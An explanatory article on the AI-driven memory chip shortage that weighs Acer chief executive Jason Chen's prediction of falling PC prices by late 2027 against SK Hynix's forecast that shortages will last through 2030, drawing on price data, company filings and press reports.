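# Acer's rebuttal of SK Hynix's forecast that the memory shortage will last to 2030

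## How the memory market works and why AI made memory scarce

Jason Chen, head of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, expects PC prices to start falling in late 2027 and rejects talk of a memory shortage lasting to 2030, according to TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027*. Kwak Noh-Jung, head of the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Each company gains if people believe its forecast, because customers who fear years of scarcity agree to buy more memory from sellers like SK Hynix at higher prices, while suppliers who fear a glut accept lower prices from buyers like Acer.

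### Kinds of memory and who buys them

DRAM is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. It holds what the processor is using and loses its contents when the power is off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so it serves as storage in phones and in the solid-state drives (SSDs) of PCs and data centres. Makers of PCs, phones and servers buy both, but the market has shifted towards business customers. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale in New York, cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that business customers' share of the memory market grew from 26.5% in 2020 to 43.1% in 2025 and will pass half in 2027.

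Ordinary DRAM comes in successive standards. DDR5 is the current one, and since new PCs and new servers both use it, a laptop maker such as Acer competes with cloud companies for it. DDR4 is the older standard. Its buyers include people building cheaper PCs around older processors and, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), cloud companies too. (TrendForce is a Taiwanese market researcher whose price surveys most of the industry's press relies on.)

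High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM. Memory makers stack up to a dozen or so DRAM chips and connect them through microscopic holes in the silicon. The stack sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory could. Nvidia and the other companies that design AI processors buy HBM.

Very few companies make memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took more than 90% of DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC that SK Hynix cites. Five companies together took more than 90% of NAND flash revenue.

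### How AI demand drew wafers away from PC memory

A memory factory puts 12-inch silicon discs, called wafers, through several hundred processing steps and then cuts them into chips. The number of wafers it can process in a month hardly changes in the short run. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, S&P Global, 2026) notes that the same production lines make HBM and standard DRAM. A maker therefore has to decide whether each wafer becomes HBM, server DRAM or PC DRAM.

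HBM needs much more wafer than DDR5 for the same amount of memory, because its chips are larger and more of them fail. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) reports that Raghu Sriramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, put the ratio at roughly three to one at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. Sumit Sadana, a Micron executive, has given the same ratio for HBM3E, a recent generation, saying that making 100 bits of it reduces DDR supply by about 300 bits. TrendForce expects the squeeze to worsen with later generations. Both men work for a company that profits from tight supply, but it is not disputed that HBM uses more wafer per bit.

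A hypothetical maker with 100 wafers can produce 300 units of DDR5, at three units per wafer. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM, which yields only one unit per wafer, it produces 240 units of DDR5 and 20 of HBM. AI customers gain 20 units, but buyers of ordinary DRAM lose 60, so the world's total supply of memory falls by 40 units even though every machine in the factory is still running.

HBM brings in more revenue per wafer than traditional DRAM, even though each wafer yields only a third as many bits. In 2025 HBM sold for more than five times the price of traditional DRAM per gigabyte, according to Gartner figures cited by SK Hynix. At five times the price, a wafer of HBM brings in about 1.7 times the revenue. HBM costs more to package and test, so the gain in profit was smaller than that, but it was evidently large enough for makers to shift production to HBM.

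HBM's price premium over conventional DRAM shrank in late 2025 because conventional DRAM prices jumped. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes the jump to cloud companies, which had begun to buy ordinary servers as well as AI servers. Running AI models for users (inference) takes a good deal of conventional computing around the AI processor. HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and TrendForce expected the multiple to drop to between one and two by the end of 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. A wafer yields three times as many bits of DDR5 as of HBM, so a wafer of server DDR5 earns more than a wafer of HBM when the multiple is below three. Some makers therefore moved capacity back to DDR5. By November 2025 they were also basing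 prices more on revenue per wafer and less on the price per bit, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025).

PC makers got little relief from this, since the wafers moved out of HBM production went to servers. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Sep. 2025* (2025) had already reported that memory makers were prioritizing servers and HBM, "significantly tightening PC DRAM availability". A year later, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), the big memory makers were still delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers for 2026, but TrendForce thought PC DRAM supply could shrink in 2027 as more capacity moves to servers. SK Hynix likewise tells its investors that orders for HBM and server memory have left much less DRAM for PCs, phones and other consumer devices.

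PC memory is now scarce because HBM and server memory both compete with it, so a slump in HBM alone would probably not free much supply. Server demand would also have to ease, and it shows few signs of doing so. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts the rise in the big cloud companies' capital spending at 98% in 2026, with memory taking 47% of the total, although higher memory prices account for part of that increase.

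SK Hynix makes NAND flash in separate factories from its DRAM, so HBM production does not directly take wafers from NAND. But data centres want large SSDs to store what AI systems read and write, and makers have put their limited cleanroom space and investment budgets into HBM first. Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that by June 2026 supply constraints had spread from HBM to nearly every category of memory.

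### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

Large buyers pay contract prices. Memory makers negotiate these every month or quarter with device makers and module makers, the firms that buy chips and sell them on as memory sticks and drives, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). Jeong explained in *D-RAM and NAND Flash August Fixed Transaction Prices 'Stable'* that many DRAM contracts run by the quarter, so prices tend to jump in January, April, July and October and move less in between. An outsider can therefore learn little from a flat price in May or August.

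The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery on the open market. It changes daily, which makes it attractive as an early signal, but trading volumes are small. In the second week of September 2026, spot trading in DRAM was limited and purchases of DDR5 were low (TrendForce, *Memory Spot Price Update*, 2026). Spot and contract prices can also move differently, so people can usually find a price to support either the claim that the market has turned or the claim that it has not. In July 2026, contract price increases were slowing while DDR5 spot prices kept climbing (Han, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*, 2026). In September, spot prices for one common type of NAND flash wafer fell 2.7% in a week, although the average NAND price set a record that month (Edaily, *D램·낸드 가격 9월에도 사상 최고…상승 속도는 주춤*, 2026).

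Long-term agreements commit a memory maker and a customer to several years of supply. SK Hynix told investors that it and its customers typically settle quantities and prices at the time of purchase, but the industry has been moving away from that. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found that all of the big three were signing longer and larger agreements with fewer customers. Some of these contracts contain price bands, and 蘇 reports that sellers bound by them were raising server DRAM prices by less than the market average in late 2026. Large customers thus get secure supply and some price protection, while everyone else competes for the remaining supply. The general manager of Team Group, a Taiwanese module maker, said in September 2026 that module makers had been receiving notices about supply (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply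 as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*).

Burke and colleagues think the agreements may have ended the industry's cycle of boom and bust. It seems early to say so, because the agreements have yet to go through a fall in demand, when a customer with too much memory would want to renegotiate.

### Why new supply takes years

High prices bring more supply, but slowly. SK Hynix began building its first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2025 and expects to take two years, until the first quarter of 2027, to open the first part of its cleanroom, the dust-free hall where production happens. The machines come from a handful of suppliers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and can take over a year to arrive in busy periods. The company then has to run its first wafers, a large share of which fail, and raise output step by step. Its M15X extension at Cheongju had a cleanroom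 in October 2025 and took in its first wafers in early 2026, but most of that capacity is meant for HBM and other advanced DRAM.

SK Hynix has also promised to double its wafer capacity within five years. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, acknowledged that this timetable would do little to end the shortage sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix files to raise up to 29 billion in Nasdaq listing*.

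The company's sales figures show how little it can increase supply in the meantime. Its average DRAM price rose by about 25% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and about 65% in the first quarter of 2026, roughly doubling over the two quarters. The number of bits it sold rose by a few per cent in the first of those quarters and did not rise in the second.

The same delay causes the busts. Makers commit to factories when demand is strong, but the factories may open after demand has weakened. Memory prices began to fall in the third quarter of 2022, and in 2023 SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won. In the first three months of 2026 it earned 40.3 trillion won (about $26 billion). Its prospectus lists recurring oversupply as the first risk to investors, which is a reason for caution about its chief executive's forecast of a shortage until 2030.

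### A shortage is different from a high price

A shortage exists when buyers cannot get the quantity they want at the quoted price. If a PC maker can get all the DDR5 it orders next month but must pay five times last year's price, its problem is cost rather than a shortage.

A shortage and a high price are easy to confuse because a high price also ends a shortage. As memory gets more expensive, some buyers drop out. TrendForce expects laptop shipments to fall 10.5% in 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*, and other buyers can get some of the memory those laptops would have needed. Supply can "catch up with demand" this way without makers producing more chips, while the price stays high. But contract prices adjust only every month or quarter, so for a while makers may have more orders than chips and must ration.

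SK Hynix told investors that demand had exceeded its available supply in recent quarters, and that in such periods it may have to allocate output among customers, products and markets. Chen says that supply of most kinds of memory and SSD has already caught up and that only high-end parts are short, TechSpot reports. He still expects PC prices to keep rising for a while. The two companies' statements conflict less than they appear to, because a cloud company may be waiting for server modules in the same week that a laptop maker gets its full order of ordinary DDR5 at a high price.

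Stockpiling also makes it harder to judge real demand for memory. According to Notebookcheck, PC makers were trying to build up more than ten weeks of memory in the summer of 2026 despite weak sales, because they feared tighter supply later. Such orders worsen a shortage while they last, then stop once buyers have enough stock. SK Hynix itself warns in its prospectus that current orders may overstate what end users need.

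### How far prices rose

The most widely quoted series is the average contract price of an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip for PCs, which TrendForce publishes at the end of each month through its DRAMeXchange service. The 2025 figures below come from The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July* and Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025). The last figure comes from the price table in TrendForce (2026). The June 2025 price is calculated from the 50% rise reported for July.

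| Month | DDR4 8Gb contract price | Multiple of June 2025 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $2.60 | 1.0 | The Asia Business Daily (derived) |
| July 2025 | $3.90 | 1.5 | The Asia Business Daily |
| September 2025 | $6.30 | 2.4 | Financial News |
| October 2025 | $7.00 | 2.7 | Financial News |
| August 2026 | $25.00 | 9.6 | Notebookcheck |
| September 2026 | $26.00 | 10.0 | TrendForce |

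That is a tenfold rise in fifteen months. The rise slowed to about 4% a month in August and September 2026, which still compounds to 60% a year. The starting price was low. The same chip had cost $1.30 in August 2023, near the bottom of the last bust, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Prices Fall in August... DDR5 Expected to Rise in Q4*.

The tenfold rise probably overstates how much memory prices rose overall. The largest makers have been abandoning DDR4, an old product, so its buyers faced shrinking supply as well as competition from AI. According to a Gartner forecast cited by SK Hynix, traditional DRAM cost on average about three times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. PC makers also buy much of their memory as finished modules, and TrendForce's table for 30 September lists a 16-gigabyte DDR4 laptop module at $275. That is about $17 a gigabyte, a third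 less than the loose chip. Shop prices, however, kept up with the chip's price. Burke and colleagues found that 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits had risen 363% since September 2025, to 4.6 times the old price, compared with 4.1 times for the DDR4 chip over the same twelve months.

Forecasters did not foresee the price rise. In early September 2025, TrendForce expected contract prices to peak late that year and fall from early 2026 as new capacity arrived. The DDR4 chip cost about $6 at the time. In October 2026 it cost $26. TrendForce was then forecasting that ordinary DRAM contract prices would rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

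## What Acer's CEO predicted

Jason Chen made his remarks on the morning of 19 September 2026, when reporters at a forum on management and AI asked him when PC prices would stop rising, according to 三立新聞網's *電腦漲勢見反轉？* (2026). His forecast is therefore a set of spoken answers, and no two outlets wrote down quite the same ones. Two of the fullest accounts are 數位時代's *記憶體真的缺貨？* (2026), which reprints a story from the Taiwanese financial news service MoneyDJ, and 快科技's *存储紧缺部分改善 宏碁预判：PC价格2027年下半年反转* (2026), from a Chinese technology site. Between them, the Chinese and English reports credit Chen with these claims:

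- DDR4 and ordinary DDR5 are in ample supply, and DDR4 prices have started to fall. Only some high-end parts are short.
- Price quotes are disorderly, with some sellers asking high prices while others hurry to sell cheaply.
- New factories and Chinese expansion will loosen memory prices by about the middle of 2027.
- Memory suppliers talk up scarcity because they want to keep their margins.
- PC prices will rise by 5% to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, keep rising into early 2027, level off around the middle of the year and then fall.
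- Acer's memory will cost it less on average in 2027 than in 2026.
- The shortage cannot last until 2030.

Chen's claims about supply and PC prices appear in much the same form in several reports. There is weaker evidence for what he said about 2030 and about margins, the claims that made the English headlines.

### The 2030 claim and SK Hynix

Chen's best-known line is "It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030!" GamesRadar+'s *Supply has been consistently available* credits the quote to Taiwan's Economic Daily News and warns that it is a translation. TechRadar's *Is the RAM crisis overblown?* quotes the same sentence from the same newspaper, via the hardware site VideoCardz. *When Will PC Prices Drop?* (Harper, 2026) credits a sister paper, United Daily News, and reports that Chen called a "decade-long" shortage impossible. All three versions therefore come from one Taiwanese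 newspaper group.

The Chinese-language accounts are vaguer. 快科技 reports Chen as saying that the memory shortage cannot last forever, and 數位時代 does not mention 2030 at all. He may well have given the date, since reporters often quote different lines from the same exchange. But the difference matters, because if the shortage ended in 2032, the vaguer forecast would be right and the one about 2030 would be wrong.

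Chen does not name SK Hynix in any of these reports. TechSpot itself contrasted his view with those of Kwak, Micron's chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra and Chen Li-bai, the chairman of the module maker Adata, who expected high prices for another decade. Harper linked the "decade-long" shortage to an older story about Lenovo, a PC maker, which expected high memory costs until 2030. By September, several companies had named 2030 or later, so Acer's Chen was probably responding to a general view of the market, though his claim still contradicts Kwak's forecast.

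TechSpot also describes the memory makers as Acer's rivals, which is misleading because Acer buys memory from them. Acer sells memory sticks under its own brand, as GamesRadar+ notes, but it makes no memory chips, so at most it competes with module makers like Adata. Harper wrongly tells readers not to confuse Acer's chairman, Chen Chun-sheng, with its CEO, Jason Chen. They are the same man, who holds both posts and uses an English first name.

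### What he called scarce

In the most specific account, from 快科技, Chen's example of a part Acer still had trouble getting was LPDDR5X-9600, a fast, low-power DRAM used in laptops with Nvidia's new N1 and N1X processors. Those laptops are expensive and sell in small numbers, so he expected the shortage to have little effect on Acer's total shipments. TechSpot lists the N1X itself among the scarce parts, apparently because someone relaying his remarks confused the processor with the memory.

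The reports also disagree about processors. Harper reports that Acer is still short of mid-range and cheap CPUs, which would be a serious problem for a company that sells many inexpensive laptops. Lee (2026) reports in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says* that CPUs are no longer in short supply, and 數位時代 reports that their supply is roughly normal. According to 快科技, Chen said the exception was some CPUs tied to particular Microsoft projects, such as "Small Core" products. Harper's version appears to be a garbled account of that exception.

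Another translation problem affects Chen's main claim about memory. GamesRadar+ quotes Chen as saying that "supply has been consistently available" and that there are many potential sellers but few buyers, which sounds as if Acer had never struggled to get memory. In 快科技's Chinese text, Chen says that new supply keeps arriving, so many people want to sell to Acer but few want to buy from it. The buyers here are Acer's own customers, so Chen was describing weak demand for PCs as well as a better supply of memory.

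He had said something similar two weeks earlier at a product launch in Berlin. About half of Acer's channel customers (the distributors and retailers that stock its PCs) were choosing lower specifications, and another 20% to 30% were postponing purchases until prices fell, according to 三立新聞網's *宏碁：記憶體漲幅減緩 低價庫存與AI地端商機支撐PC買氣* (2026). Some of the improvement in supply may therefore have come from lower demand rather than new production.

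Chen's claim that DDR4 was getting cheaper is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's DDR4 contract price, which was still rising in September. It could still be true, because TrendForce publishes an average and Chen was describing a market in which quotes had diverged. *記憶體真的缺貨？* (Natsu, 2026) reports him saying that contract prices themselves were fluctuating at a high level. An average can rise slightly while a few sellers with too much DDR4 offer it to Acer at a discount. Outsiders do not see those offers, so this part of his account rests largely on his word.

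His remarks alarmed investors in Taiwanese memory companies. The analyst Chou Tai-yun argued that they applied only to PC memory and that server memory and HBM were still short, according to 三立新聞網's *股民聽到「記憶體不缺」嚇壞！專家曝「3指標轉弱」才危險*. This seems fair, since every example Chen gave was a PC part. *記憶體到底缺不缺？* (吳, 2026) reports that K.S. Pua, the head of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs SSD controller chips, retorted that only Acer was not suffering.

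### Why he expected memory prices to fall

數位時代 explains how Chen reached his date. A new chip factory usually takes one and a half to two years from the start of construction to the start of output. The current shortage began at the end of 2025, so he expected new capacity to be arriving in full around the middle of 2027 and parts prices to ease by then.

Chen's calculation favors his conclusion because he uses the short end of his own range. Eighteen months from the end of 2025 is the middle of 2027, but two years is the end of 2027. He also assumes that memory makers broke ground as soon as prices jumped and that a new factory eases the shortage as soon as it opens. SK Hynix's Yongin site will have only the first part of a cleanroom after two years. However, work there began well before the end of 2025, and other projects may have had a similar head start. The method gives a plausible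 earliest date for relief, but it cannot show how much memory will arrive or whether AI companies will buy it all.

He also thought Chinese makers would put downward pressure on prices by adding capacity for older kinds of memory. This part of his argument depends on how much of that memory PC makers outside China can and will use, but not on his construction timetable, because some of the memory was already on sale.

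### The charge that suppliers talk up scarcity

The accusation is weaker in accounts closer to the Taiwanese reporting. Morales (2026), in *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears*, gives the strongest version, that suppliers are exaggerating to protect their margins, which they want to keep high for as long as possible. Lee reports only that suppliers of all kinds of parts were still raising prices and that Chen found some of the increases hard to justify. In Natsu's account, Chen responded to suppliers who kept predicting higher prices by saying that supply and demand were not as simple as people imagined.

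The reports give good grounds for thinking Chen said that memory makers enjoy high margins and would like to keep them, which is true of almost any seller. The main evidence that he also accused them of publishing forecasts they do not believe is Morales's headline. Chen does not appear to have offered any evidence about what the suppliers privately expect.

數位時代 also reports that he complained about more than memory. He described "tech inflation" affecting SSDs, circuit boards and the glass-fibre cloth inside them, contract chipmaking, and packaging and testing, and he remarked on some suppliers' extremely high margins. If these other costs stay high, cheaper memory will reverse only part of the rise in laptop prices.

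### When PC prices turn

The outlets give noticeably different dates for the same prediction.

| Report | What Chen expected for PC prices |
|---|---|
| TechRadar | Fall by mid-2027 |
| 三立新聞網 | May start to fall around mid-2027 |
| TechSpot | Peak in the first half of 2027, then ease |
| Harper | Fall from the third quarter of 2027 |
| 快科技 | Average price peaks in mid-2027 and may fall in the second half |
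| Lee | Reverse in the second half of 2027 |
| Natsu | Steady from the second half of 2027 at the earliest |
| 數位時代 | Stop rising around mid-2027; Acer hopes for a fall by the end of the year |

Most of the disagreement between the reports disappears once the end of the price increases is separated from the start of the decline. According to 三立新聞網, Chen said that changes in the cost of parts reach the price of a finished PC about half a year later. If parts become cheaper by the middle of 2027, PCs should follow by the end of that year, which matches the order of events in 數位時代. TechRadar seems to have confused the date of the peak with the date of the fall. A fair test of Chen's forecast would therefore be whether PCs cost less at the end of 2027 than they did that summer, though he said the timing would depend on supply and demand.

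Even if prices fall from their peak as Chen forecasts, PCs could still cost more than in September 2026. A hypothetical laptop that costs $1,000 that month would cost $1,210 after a 10% rise in the fourth quarter and another 10% rise in the first quarter of 2027. A 10% cut late in 2027 would bring it down to $1,089.

The predicted price increase for the fourth quarter ranges from 5% to 20% because laptops with more memory and larger SSDs go up by more. Chen also cited research firms' forecasts that worldwide PC shipments could fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, though he thought higher average prices might hold up the industry's revenue. Acer's interest in these predictions is mixed, because hearing that prices will rise for two more quarters gives customers a reason to buy now but gives those who can wait a year a reason to delay.

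### Acer's stock of cheaper parts

Acer bought parts before prices rose. DIGITIMES's *宏碁備料推升庫存創高 陳俊聖：PC售價漲勢趨緩* (2026) reports that its inventory had reached a record by June 2026. In Berlin in early September, Chen said that the company had stocked up at low prices and that its inventory was slightly above the six to eight weeks he considers healthy, according to 三立新聞網. The record is probably in money, which would explain why the inventory is only slightly above that range in weeks. Higher part prices would raise its value even if Acer held no more parts.

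On 19 September he said that Acer's inventory was still high by historical standards, but that the company was not hoarding cheap parts to wait for prices to rise. It adjusted its purchases as the market moved and valued its parts at their moving average cost, according to 數位時代.

Under that method, a company values each part at the average price it paid for all such parts in stock and updates the average with every purchase. Suppose Acer holds 100 memory modules that cost $50 each and buys 100 more at $100. The average is now $75. If it uses 50 modules and replaces them at $100, the average rises to about $81, although the market price has not changed. The average keeps rising towards $100 as Acer uses up the cheaper modules.

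This helps to explain how Chen could say both that memory was plentiful and that PC prices would keep rising for two more quarters. Acer had not yet passed on all of the earlier cost increases. When memory gets cheaper, a company with a lot of expensive stock also takes longer to benefit. Acer's stock also makes it a less reliable judge of a shortage, because a buyer with more than two months of inventory can turn down a high quote and wait for a better one, which a smaller PC maker with no inventory cannot do.

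Chen predicted that Acer's average memory cost had a chance of being lower in 2027 than in 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖槓上哲哲！記憶體到底缺不缺？* (2026). Natsu reports the same about the cost of the memory and SSDs that Acer holds. This may be Chen's boldest near-term prediction, though it has received less attention than the remark about 2030.

The reports don't make clear whether Chen was comparing Acer's average costs for 2026 and 2027 or the cost of the parts it has in stock at the end of each year. The first would be a bolder prediction. Suppose a module's price rises steadily from $100 to $200 during 2026, averaging $150. If the price then falls steadily through 2027, it has to drop by more than half, to below $100, for the 2027 average to be lower. Acer's cheap early stock reduces its average cost for 2026, so the price would have to fall even further. If Chen meant the cost of parts in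 stock at year-end, a modest fall in prices would be enough.

### His record as a forecaster

Few of Chen's earlier statements included a date that has since passed. Judging by the DIGITIMES headline *Acer CEO flags China's role in prolonging global memory shortage*, he said in November 2025 that China might prolong the shortage. Ten months later, he expected Chinese supply to help end it. He may have changed his mind as Chinese output grew, and his earlier remark gave no date to check it against.

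In February 2026, Acer's CEO said that supply problems would last at least until the middle of the year. They did, but he deserves only a little credit, because he gave only a minimum and would have been equally right if the problems had lasted another five years. For the same reason, the statement shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction that the shortage would end in mid-2026.

Acer's forecasts of PC prices have been less accurate. In June, Chen said that the rise in prices was slowing, DIGITIMES reports. On 30 July a manager at Acer's Taiwan business went further and predicted that the year's increases would peak in the third quarter and level off or fluctuate slightly in the fourth, according to 中央社's *宏碁：PC漲價高峰落在第3季 商用需求第4季回溫* (2026). Seven weeks later Chen expected fourth-quarter increases of 5% to 20%, and only the bottom of that range might count as levelling off. The manager's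 forecast was too optimistic about a quarter that was only two months away.

Chen's comment in Berlin that memory prices were rising more slowly has proved more accurate. DDR4 contract prices were climbing far more slowly than in the summer of 2025. But he was describing the market at the time, which is easier than predicting when prices will turn. He has not yet made a successful forecast of that kind, so the case for late 2027 depends on his arguments about supply.

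## What SK Hynix predicted, and whether it is protecting its margins

Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK Hynix's parent company, SK Group, told reporters at an Nvidia conference in March 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK chairman warns global memory shortage may last through 2030* (2026). That was six months before Chen dismissed the idea. Chey said adding wafers takes at least four to five years, so the industry would probably stay more than 20% short until 2030 (Star News Korea, 2026). Kwak made the same forecast in July and August, and the company repeated it in October.

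### The forecast in July, August and October

In July, Kwak gave an interview after SK Hynix's shares began trading in New York. He expected 2027 to bring the worst memory chip shortage in the industry's history and demand to exceed his company's capacity until after 2030, according to 杨 in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺*.

On 27 August he spoke at a ceremony in Indiana, where SK Hynix is building a packaging plant. Asked how long the shortage would last, he said nobody could know for certain, but that he saw no clear sign of a downturn and expected the shortage to continue to the end of 2030, according to 赵, in *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底，之后需求也无需担心*. He was not worried about the years after 2030. Reuters reported that he expected demand to moderate rather than drop sharply if a slowdown came.

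On 28 October, SK Hynix published record third-quarter results and again predicted that supply would fall short through 2030. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that managers told analysts on the call that the company's DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029.

The July version extends furthest into the future, but it compares demand only with SK Hynix's own capacity, so it could still be right in 2031 even if Samsung or a Chinese maker had chips to spare. The August and October versions cover the whole market, so a general glut in 2029 would prove them wrong. Most headlines omit Kwak's admission that nobody knows for certain. That admission makes the forecast a best guess, and he did not say how likely he thought it was.

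None of the versions is specifically about PC memory. SK Hynix expects PC and phone shipments to fall because memory is expensive and scarce, but it expects AI demand to more than make up for the drop. Laptop makers could therefore find memory easier to get even if Kwak is right.

None of them mentions a price, either. High enough prices would end a shortage in the strict sense, so for one to last four years, makers would have to keep selling below that level. That is possible under long contracts with price limits but would be odd everywhere else. Kwak is probably predicting something closer to four years of high prices, with some rationing.

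### Kwak's reasons

In its October forecast, SK Hynix expected demand for memory to grow faster than supply. Kim Woo-Hyun, the finance chief, cited forecasts that the big cloud companies would raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027. He expected the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by about 40% a year until 2030. He said supply could not keep up because the newest manufacturing processes are hard to run and new factories take a long time to build. He therefore thought the DRAM market could grow by only about 25% in 2027.

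Chey had predicted that total demand for memory would grow by 50% to 60% that year, according to 华尔街见闻's *SK海力士董事长：价格涨太快，我很抱歉*. If supply and demand were equal in 2026, and demand then grew by 55% and supply by 25%, makers could fill 81% of orders in 2027 (125 divided by 155). That is close to the shortfall of more than 20% that Chey described in March, so the company's numbers are roughly consistent. But they cover only one year, and a shortage lasting to 2030 would require several more years of rapid growth in AI spending, for which the company mostly offers market forecasts.

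Kwak also said in July that customers were signing long contracts because they believed the shortage would last. This is reasonable evidence for his forecast, since cloud companies know their own building plans better than he does. But it is partly circular, because their belief comes partly from what memory makers tell them.

Kwak's most distinctive argument is that customised memory will make the next downturn milder than earlier ones. Memory used to be a standard product, so a maker that produced too much could only dump the excess on the market. AI companies increasingly want memory made to their own designs, which makers produce only when a customer has asked for it. Kwak thinks this ties supply more closely to demand.

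That seems right for the customised chips themselves, but less so for the factories. If an AI company cancelled an order for custom HBM, SK Hynix could switch the same production lines back to ordinary DRAM, and the surplus would appear in that market. A chip made for one customer is also harder to sell to anyone else. Chey is more cautious than Kwak on this point. He said in August that the memory cycle would become much longer but not disappear, according to Financial News' *Chey Tae-won Says He Is Reviewing Semiconductor Plant Construction* (2026).

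The claim that there is no sign of a downturn is the weakest of the reasons. It was fair in August 2026. The day before Kwak spoke, Nvidia had forecast a 70% rise in revenue for its next fiscal year. But memory prices can turn within a few months, so calm in 2026 is weak evidence about 2029.

Some large customers are reportedly moving from HBM stacks of 12 chips to stacks of eight. Managers told analysts that this showed how scarce HBM was, because customers were spreading a limited supply over more processors. They also expected larger chips in the next generation to offset much of the lost capacity. The managers may well be right, but the change also shows that AI companies can use less memory per processor when they have to, and some may keep doing so after supply improves.

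### How binding the agreements are

According to SK hynix (2026), the company had long-term agreements with about ten customers when it published its second-quarter results. By late October it had agreements with 14, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, describes all 14 customers as cloud companies, but Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) describes them as major customers, including the large cloud companies. Evertiq's description is probably right, since Korean reports of the call use the same wording.

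The agreements usually run for five years, and some customers have asked for longer. 권 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that customers also put down deposits, which are meant to ensure that their purchase plans turn into real orders. The deposits make the agreements firmer than a letter of intent. A company that expected memory to be plentiful and cheap in 2028 would have little reason to pay a deposit for it in 2026.

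Under the agreements, though, the price still follows the market, within a range that SK Hynix agrees with each customer. If the market price fell, these customers would pay less too, down to the bottom of the range. The agreements are therefore better evidence of how much memory the customers expect to need than of what they expect it to cost. The reports don't give the width of the ranges or the size of the deposits. A customer with a small deposit might rather lose it than take chips it couldn't use.

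The claim that everything is sold out through 2029 is considerably less firm, because much of that memory is not yet under contract. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, separates the volume customers have signed for from the volume they are still discussing, and SK Hynix reaches "sold out" only by adding the two. Managers said the talks were based on specific purchasing plans and very likely to end in orders. But the company also intends to keep the contracted share at around half over the longer term and to use the rest flexibly as the market changes.

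The agreements also provide the least public evidence for 2030, the year on which Chen and Kwak disagree most sharply. SK Hynix has given a contracted share for 2027 and 2028 but none for 2029 or 2030. Five-year agreements signed in 2026 should still be running in 2030, so the contracted share for that year should not be zero.

SK Hynix has also described demand as about double supply, though accounts of the figure differ. In October, managers said in an answer about HBM that customers were requesting more than twice what the company could supply. In August, Chey said all his customers wanted nearly twice as much as they had originally needed, and Financial News reported that he compared their demand with this year's level.

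Such requests probably include padding. 华尔街见闻 carried a report from a Shanghai newspaper that most customers of the big three had been allotted 60% to 70% of what they first requested for 2027. A customer that needs 100 units and expects to get 60% of its request has a reason to ask for 167. If every customer does this, requests exceed real needs by two-thirds. The deposits limit the padding only in the contracts that require them.

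### What SK Hynix earns from scarcity

Chen is right that memory makers have margins worth protecting. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, which it reports as an operating margin of 80%. The growth rates that Nam reports imply a margin of about 47% a year earlier.

| Trillion won | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
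|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 79.3 | 104.6 | +25.3 |
| Operating profit | 60.5 | 83.3 | +22.8 |
| Operating costs | 18.8 | 21.3 | +2.5 |
| Operating margin | 76.3% | 79.7% | +3.3 points |

About 90% of the extra revenue became profit. SK Hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM than in the previous quarter, but most of the extra revenue came from price increases, which averaged more than 25% for DRAM and about 25% for NAND flash.

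By these figures, if SK Hynix had sold the same chips at the same cost but for 10% less, its quarterly profit would have been 10.5 trillion won, or about 13%, lower. If prices had halved, its margin would still have been 59%. The company has a lot of money at stake in what its customers expect, but it could lose much of its pricing power and remain very profitable.

SK Hynix plans to return a large part of the money to shareholders, about 100 trillion won for 2026, with at least 30 trillion won in dividends and more than 60 trillion won in share purchases. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, says this is on top of an earlier purchase of 40 trillion won, but Nam makes clear that the total includes it. The company expects to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026.

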